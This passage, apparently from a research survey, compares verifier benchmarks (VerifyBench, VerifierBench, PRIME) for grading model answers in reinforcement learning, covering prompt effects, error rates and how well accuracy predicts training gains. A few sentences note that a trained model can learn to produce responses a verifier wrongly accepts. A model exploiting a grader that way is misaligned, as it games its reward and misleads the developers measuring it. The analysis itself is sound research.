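| Qwen2.5-7B | VerifierBench | 65.4 | 39.8 | 177 | 169 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | VerifyBench | 60.9 | 45.0 | 131 | 260 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | VerifierBench | 78.5 | 61.7 | 118 | 97 |
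| Qwen2.5-72B | VerifyBench | 63.0 | 50.0 | 106 | 264 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | VerifierBench | 81.8 | 62.2 | 141 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | VerifyBench | 78.6 | 60.9 | 124 | 90 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | VerifierBench | 89.7 | 81.1 | 70 | 33 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | VerifyBench | 86.8 | 74.3 | 100 | 32 |

VerifyBench's prompt made the general models more lenient. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly accepted 264 responses with it, up from 97 with the VerifierBench prompt, while its false rejections fell by only 12. This is consistent with the prompt's loose instructions on units, form and approximation. The model's accuracy was 15.5 points lower with VerifyBench's prompt, partly because 71% of the responses in the set are incorrect. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 73% with the VerifierBench prompt and 63% with VerifyBench's, a gap of 10 points.

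For CompassVerifier-32B, by contrast, VerifyBench's prompt raised false rejections from 70 to 100 and hardly changed false acceptances. Because changing the prompt can shift two verifiers in opposite directions, no single correction to the scores would make results from different prompts comparable.

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy is 4.5 points higher with the VerifierBench prompt, but its F1 is 5.2 points higher with the VerifyBench prompt. With the VerifyBench prompt, the model recognized 46 more correct responses, but the hard set contains so many incorrect responses that the model also accepted 91 more of them, which lowered its accuracy.

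Some trained verifiers can't be scored reliably with an unfamiliar prompt. With their own prompts, the xVerify models scored 78% to 83% on VerifyBench-Hard, and a 7B verifier from Tencent scored 82.4%. Neither family followed the instructions in VerifyBench's prompt, so Liu and colleagues give no scores for them with that prompt. These models can still be useful to a developer who keeps to the input format they learned, but a benchmark that requires the same prompt for every verifier can't rank them fairly. Li and colleagues also found that verifiers are highly sensitive to the structure of their input.

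The prompts differ in output format as well as wording. The VerifierBench prompt requires an immediate verdict, while VerifyBench's requires an analysis first. Zheng and colleagues stress the importance of reasoning for verification, and Qwen2.5-72B did much better on VerifierBench when they let it reason. But on VerifyBench-Hard it did better with the immediate-verdict prompt. Reasoning may help on both benchmarks, but on VerifyBench-Hard the lenient instructions in VerifyBench's prompt may outweigh that benefit. Separating the two effects would require a test that changes the output format but keeps the grading rules the same.

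The VerifierBench prompt first asks for the letter A, B or C, then a few lines later asks for the word "CORRECT", "INCORRECT" or "INVALID". A parser that reads only letters could miss a verdict written as a word.

How a benchmark counts unreadable verifier outputs can affect the score as much as the prompt does. *AutoVerifier* counts them as incorrect, which could mean that the verifier is treated as having rejected the response or as having made an error. Suppose a verifier gives no readable verdict on 100 responses in VerifyBench-Hard, 10% of the total, and fails at the same rate on correct and incorrect responses. If these outputs count as rejections, the verifier gets credit for the 71 or so responses that are incorrect. If they count as errors, it gets no credit for any of the 100, and its score is about 7.1 points lower. On VerifyBench, where half the responses are incorrect, the difference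 would be five points.

Newer models may be less sensitive to prompts. *AutoVerifier* tested GPT-5.4-Mini on four benchmarks, both with the benchmarks' own prompts and with AutoVerifier's prompt. The scores differed by 0.2 points on VerifyBench-Hard and by no more than 0.9 on any benchmark. But the prompts all used the same two labels, and the test didn't compare giving an immediate verdict with writing an analysis first.

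Test conditions can have a large effect on a model's score. Yan and colleagues list Qwen3-4B, an older small model, at 72.4% on the hard set, but it scored 90.39% in a later test with AutoVerifier's prompt and no added code. This 18-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and CompassVerifier-32B in the original results. The 22 responses missing from the later test can explain less than two points of the difference. The rest must come from the prompt, the output settings or the way the model ran. For example, Qwen3 models can reason at length or answer directly, and switching between those modes could have a large effect.

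### What a comparable report would contain

A published score would be much easier to compare if it came with both error rates, the share of responses that were correct, the full prompt and the output format. For Qwen2.5-72B with VerifyBench's prompt, the error rates would be 36% of 291 correct responses rejected and 37% of 709 incorrect ones accepted, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±6 and ±4 points. The published details would also include whether the model could reason before its verdict, how long its output could be and how the parser handled unreadable verdicts.

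Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting most of these items in studies that use verifiers in training. Their list also includes the verifier's version, its settings for extracting answers and the rate of invalid responses. They ask researchers to report false acceptances and false rejections on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end, because both the responses and the verifier's errors can change during training.

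## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results in training

Benchmark builders justify their benchmarks by arguing that a more accurate verifier gives better rewards and so trains a better model. To test this, researchers have to train the same model several times, changing only the verifier, and compare the results with the verifiers' benchmark scores. The VerifyBench and VerifierBench papers each report a small experiment of this kind, as does the paper on PRIME, a newer benchmark.

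### VerifyBench's experiment

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general model, on the mathematics problems in DeepMath-103K. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same question, here 16. They compared five verifiers (VerifyBench scores in parentheses): Math-Verify (67%) and the judges Llama-3.2-3B (61%), Qwen3-1.7B (81%), Qwen3-4B (92%) and gpt-oss-20b (95%).

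Yan and colleagues tested the model every ten training steps on MATH-500, AMC23 (a school competition) and MinervaMath (university-level quantitative problems), averaging eight attempts at each problem. The model improved significantly with Qwen3-4B or gpt-oss-20b as the verifier, but training with weaker verifiers could make it worse. They attribute this to biased rewards, which reinforce the wrong behavior.

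Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a rough threshold, with judges at 81% accuracy or below lowering the model's performance and those at 92% or above raising it. No judge in the experiment scored between those figures, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The experiment is also weak evidence about small differences, such as the three points between Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, because Yan and colleagues plot the results as smoothed curves and report neither repeated runs nor a correlation coefficient.

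Math-Verify's overall score poorly predicts how well it should do in this experiment. It loses most of its points on multiple-choice and string answers, which matter little in a mathematics training set. On numeric answers and expressions, it averages 81%, almost the same as Qwen3-1.7B's 82%. A benchmark can predict training results well only if its mix of answer types resembles that of the training questions.

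Yan and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, in which a verifier filters responses and a model learns to imitate those that pass. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 64 responses to each training question in GSM8K and MATH, and the base model Llama-3.1-8B trained on the ones that a verifier consistently accepted. The trained model did better on all three tests with gpt-oss-20b as the filter than with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a judge that scores 73% on VerifyBench. Rejection sampling mainly tests false acceptances, because a filter with 64 responses to choose from can reject many good ones with little harm to training, but the model imitates every wrong one that passes.

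### CompassVerifier's experiment

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on Open-S1, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They removed problems with integer answers to make verification harder. They graded the final tests with Math-Verify, because the answers are easy to check, and averaged the results over 32 attempts per problem. The VerifierBench score for Math-Verify in the table is from *AutoVerifier*.

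| Verifier used as reward | VerifierBench accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify | 59.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| Tencent's 7B verifier | 78.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5 | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |
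| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8 | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |

The CompassVerifier models have the highest VerifierBench scores and gave the best training results, as their builders expected. But the training results differed much less than the benchmark scores. Qwen2.5-32B makes almost three times as many errors on VerifierBench as CompassVerifier-7B, yet a model trained with it scored only 1.6 points lower on AIME 2024 than one trained with CompassVerifier-7B. That is a difference of about half a problem per run through the test's 30 problems.

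The Tencent verifier scores almost 15 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench, but training with it produced a weaker model on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Its lead grows to 18 points when only VerifierBench's mathematics responses are counted, so the benchmark's other subjects don't explain the mismatch.

Across all six verifiers, VerifierBench accuracy accounts for about half the variation in the AIME 2024 results (R² = 0.50). Without Math-Verify, which ranks last on both measures, R² falls to 0.23. With so few verifiers and no repeated training runs, either figure could change considerably in a new experiment.

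### Why disputed cases may not predict average reward quality

VerifierBench contains only responses on which judges disagreed, but in training a verifier also marks many easy ones. Suppose 10% of training responses resemble the disputed ones, and two verifiers both judge 98% of the easy ones correctly. If they score 63.8% and 87.5% on the disputed ones, as Qwen2.5-32B and CompassVerifier-7B do on VerifierBench, their accuracy in training would be 94.6% and 97.0%, a gap of 2.4 points instead of 24. Qwen2.5-32B's score is also low partly because it was one of the judges whose disagreements helped determine which responses were included.

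The published scores imply that Qwen2.5-32B rejected about 68% of VerifierBench's correct responses and accepted about 19% of the incorrect or invalid ones. With those error rates in training, the average reward for a correct response would be only 0.13 higher than for an incorrect one. With CompassVerifier-7B's error rates, it would be 0.73 higher. Yet training with Qwen2.5-32B produced 91% of the AIME 2024 gain that training with CompassVerifier-7B did. Models can sometimes learn from very noisy rewards, but a simpler explanation is that Qwen2.5-32B judged ordinary training responses much better than disputed ones.

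A reasonable argument for giving disputed cases extra weight is that an error that is rare among all responses can be more common in the groups that change the model. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response gets the same reward, so questions that the model always gets right have no effect if the verifier grades the responses correctly. But if the verifier rejects one of 16 correct responses because of its notation, training pushes the model away from that notation.

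The harm from verifier errors also depends on how they cluster. If a verifier wrongly rejects every correct response to a question, the whole group of responses gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from it but isn't misled either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which verifier failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight responses, although some of this may reflect how hard the questions were. A benchmark with one or two responses per question can't measure this clustering.

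### PRIME's strong correlation

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a benchmark can predict training results. The benchmark has 2,530 responses to university-level problems, and 18 subject experts gave each response two labels. The outcome label records whether the final answer matches the reference. The overall label is positive only if the answer is right and follows from sound reasoning.

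Suppose a response calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for the circumference, 2π*r*. It gets 4π, which happens to be right, so the outcome label is positive, but the overall label is negative because the formula is wrong. VerifyBench and VerifierBench would count this response as correct. In a separate sample, Wang and colleagues found that 17% of responses reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

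They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on questions from several subjects for 300 steps, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The table shows each verifier's accuracy against PRIME's overall labels and the trained models' average score on seven tests.

| Verifier | PRIME accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base after training (%) | Qwen3-14B-Base after training (%) |
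|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 65.9 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.7 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Wang and colleagues report an R² of 0.937 for the smaller model and 0.920 for the larger one, based on five verifiers and excluding Math-Verify. Including Math-Verify lowers R² to about 0.59 and 0.85. Five verifiers are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.920 figure runs from about 0.25 to almost 1.

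The correlation also reflects differences in what the verifiers rewarded. The general judges checked the reasoning as well as the answer, whereas CompassVerifier's standard prompt includes an instruction to ignore the reasoning. When gpt-oss-120b checked only the answer, the models trained with it averaged 37.1% and 43.2%, about four points lower than when it also checked the reasoning. So more than half of gpt-oss-120b's lead over CompassVerifier may come from checking the reasoning rather than from comparing answers more accurately.

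PRIME's outcome labels are the closest match to what VerifyBench and VerifierBench measure. Accuracy on those labels predicts the training results less well, with an R² of about 0.55 for the smaller model and 0.44 for the larger one across the same five verifiers. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the verifiers in this experiment also rewarded sound reasoning.

Which verifier does better also depends on the test. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the larger model scored 31.6% after training with gpt-oss-120b and 40.5% after training with CompassVerifier-32B, although gpt-oss-120b was the better verifier on the seven-test average.

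PRIME also consists only of hard cases, because its builders kept responses on which gpt-oss-120b gave inconsistent verdicts over eight attempts. Its results therefore suggest that hard cases can sometimes predict average reward quality, though how well they do so may depend on the setting.

Both experiments used CompassVerifier-32B and Math-Verify, but their results differed. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training with CompassVerifier-32B led to a score on AIME 2024 12 points higher than training with Math-Verify. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the 8B model scored two points lower on that test with CompassVerifier-32B than with Math-Verify. The experiments used different base models, training questions and algorithms, so a fixed benchmark score for each verifier couldn't have predicted both results.

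### How much better verifiers improve on rules

Other comparisons also show that a large gain in accuracy can bring a small gain in training. Chen and colleagues' xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed responses, but Gupta and Joshi found that using it as a reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. One likely reason is that models adapt to the checker. In their experiments, the model learned to put its answer in the box that Math-Verify looks for, which would prevent many of the false rejections that lower Math-Verify's benchmark score.

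*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares rule-based and model-based verifiers both on fixed responses and in training. False rejections by rules did more harm as the model being trained got stronger. This makes sense because a stronger model writes more correct responses for the rules to reject. If a checker rejects 14% of correct responses, a model that is right 20% of the time loses about three rewards per 100 responses, and one that is right 80% of the time loses about 11.

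A hybrid verifier that applied rules first and then a verifier model raised results by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. A fine-tuned language-model verifier was less reliable in training than its accuracy on fixed responses suggested. After about 450 steps, its rewards no longer tracked the true accuracy of the model being trained.

Better verifiers seem to help most when answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes training on questions whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. It reports the best results with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier and calls a strong verifier crucial for such data. Feng and colleagues also report that their verifier, which can run code, gave better AIME 2024 and 2025 results than rule-based and other model-based verifiers.

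### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Verifiers with the same accuracy can train a model differently, because random errors scale the training signal by *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that the model improves if *J* is positive, but more slowly as *J* gets smaller. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, incorrect responses become more common. In the paper's experiments on writing code, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections even when *J* was the same. With *J* at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when there were no errors.

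On a balanced benchmark such as VerifyBench, *J* follows directly from accuracy:

*J* = 2 × accuracy − 1

Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy of 81% implies a *J* of 0.62. Random errors at that rate should only have slowed the training, but Gupta and Joshi list Qwen3-1.7B among the judges that made the model being trained worse. Either Qwen3-1.7B made more errors on the training responses than on VerifyBench, or its errors followed a pattern that the model learned. We can't tell which from accuracy alone. If a model can learn to write responses that a verifier wrongly accepts, such errors can do far more harm than their initial frequency suggests.

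The base model also affects how much noise a training run can tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, lowering *J* to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed.

In another experiment they cite, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that many of the test problems were in the model's training data. All three benchmark groups used Qwen models in their reinforcement-learning experiments and included MATH-500 among the tests. If those models also improve with poor rewards, the differences between verifiers will look smaller than they would with other models.

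### A fixed benchmark and a changing model

A model's responses change during training, so a verifier's error rates can rise or fall even though its score on a benchmark's fixed responses stays the same. The model's answers may become longer, use different notation or contain subtler mistakes. Some changes help the verifier, as with the model that learned to box its answers for Math-Verify.

It is uncertain how often verifiers' error rates get worse during training. Gupta and Joshi expect verifiers that use reference answers to have this problem, but call it a hypothesis, because the main evidence comes from a verifier that had no references and wasn't used in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) provides some evidence that the problem isn't general. It studies models learning to write code with weak test suites, which accept some incorrect programs. The weak tests inflated the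 training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. Test suites run programs instead of comparing answers, so reference-based verifiers may behave differently.

Some developers deal with the change by training the judge on responses from the model it will reward. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a judge trained this way gave better results than both one trained on other models' responses and gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that relied on a prompt. These judges compared several responses with each other, so the result may not carry over to verifiers that mark each response right or wrong.

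### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use many more verifiers. With 20 instead of five, the 95% confidence interval around an R² of 0.92 would run from about 0.81 to 0.97. The set should include rules, general judges and trained verifiers, with some pairs of similar accuracy but opposite kinds of error. Each verifier should train several base models from different developers, on the same questions and for the same number of steps.

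Researchers would also have to repeat each run. With 20 verifiers, three base models and three repetitions, the experiment would take 180 runs. That is a lot of compute, but without repetitions they couldn't tell whether a gap like the one between Qwen2.5-32B and CompassVerifier-7B on AIME 2024 is larger than chance would produce. The final tests should include questions written after the base models were trained, and should use a grader that didn't supply any of the rewards in training.

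During each run, people would label a random sample of the model's own responses at the start, middle and end, without seeing the verifier's verdicts, to track how both error rates change. Researchers could then check whether accuracy on VerifyBench, VerifyBench-Hard or VerifierBench predicts the final results better than error rates measured on the first few hundred training responses. If the early error rates are the better predictor, a developer choosing a verifier should get more useful information from labeling a few hundred of their own model's responses than from a public ranking.
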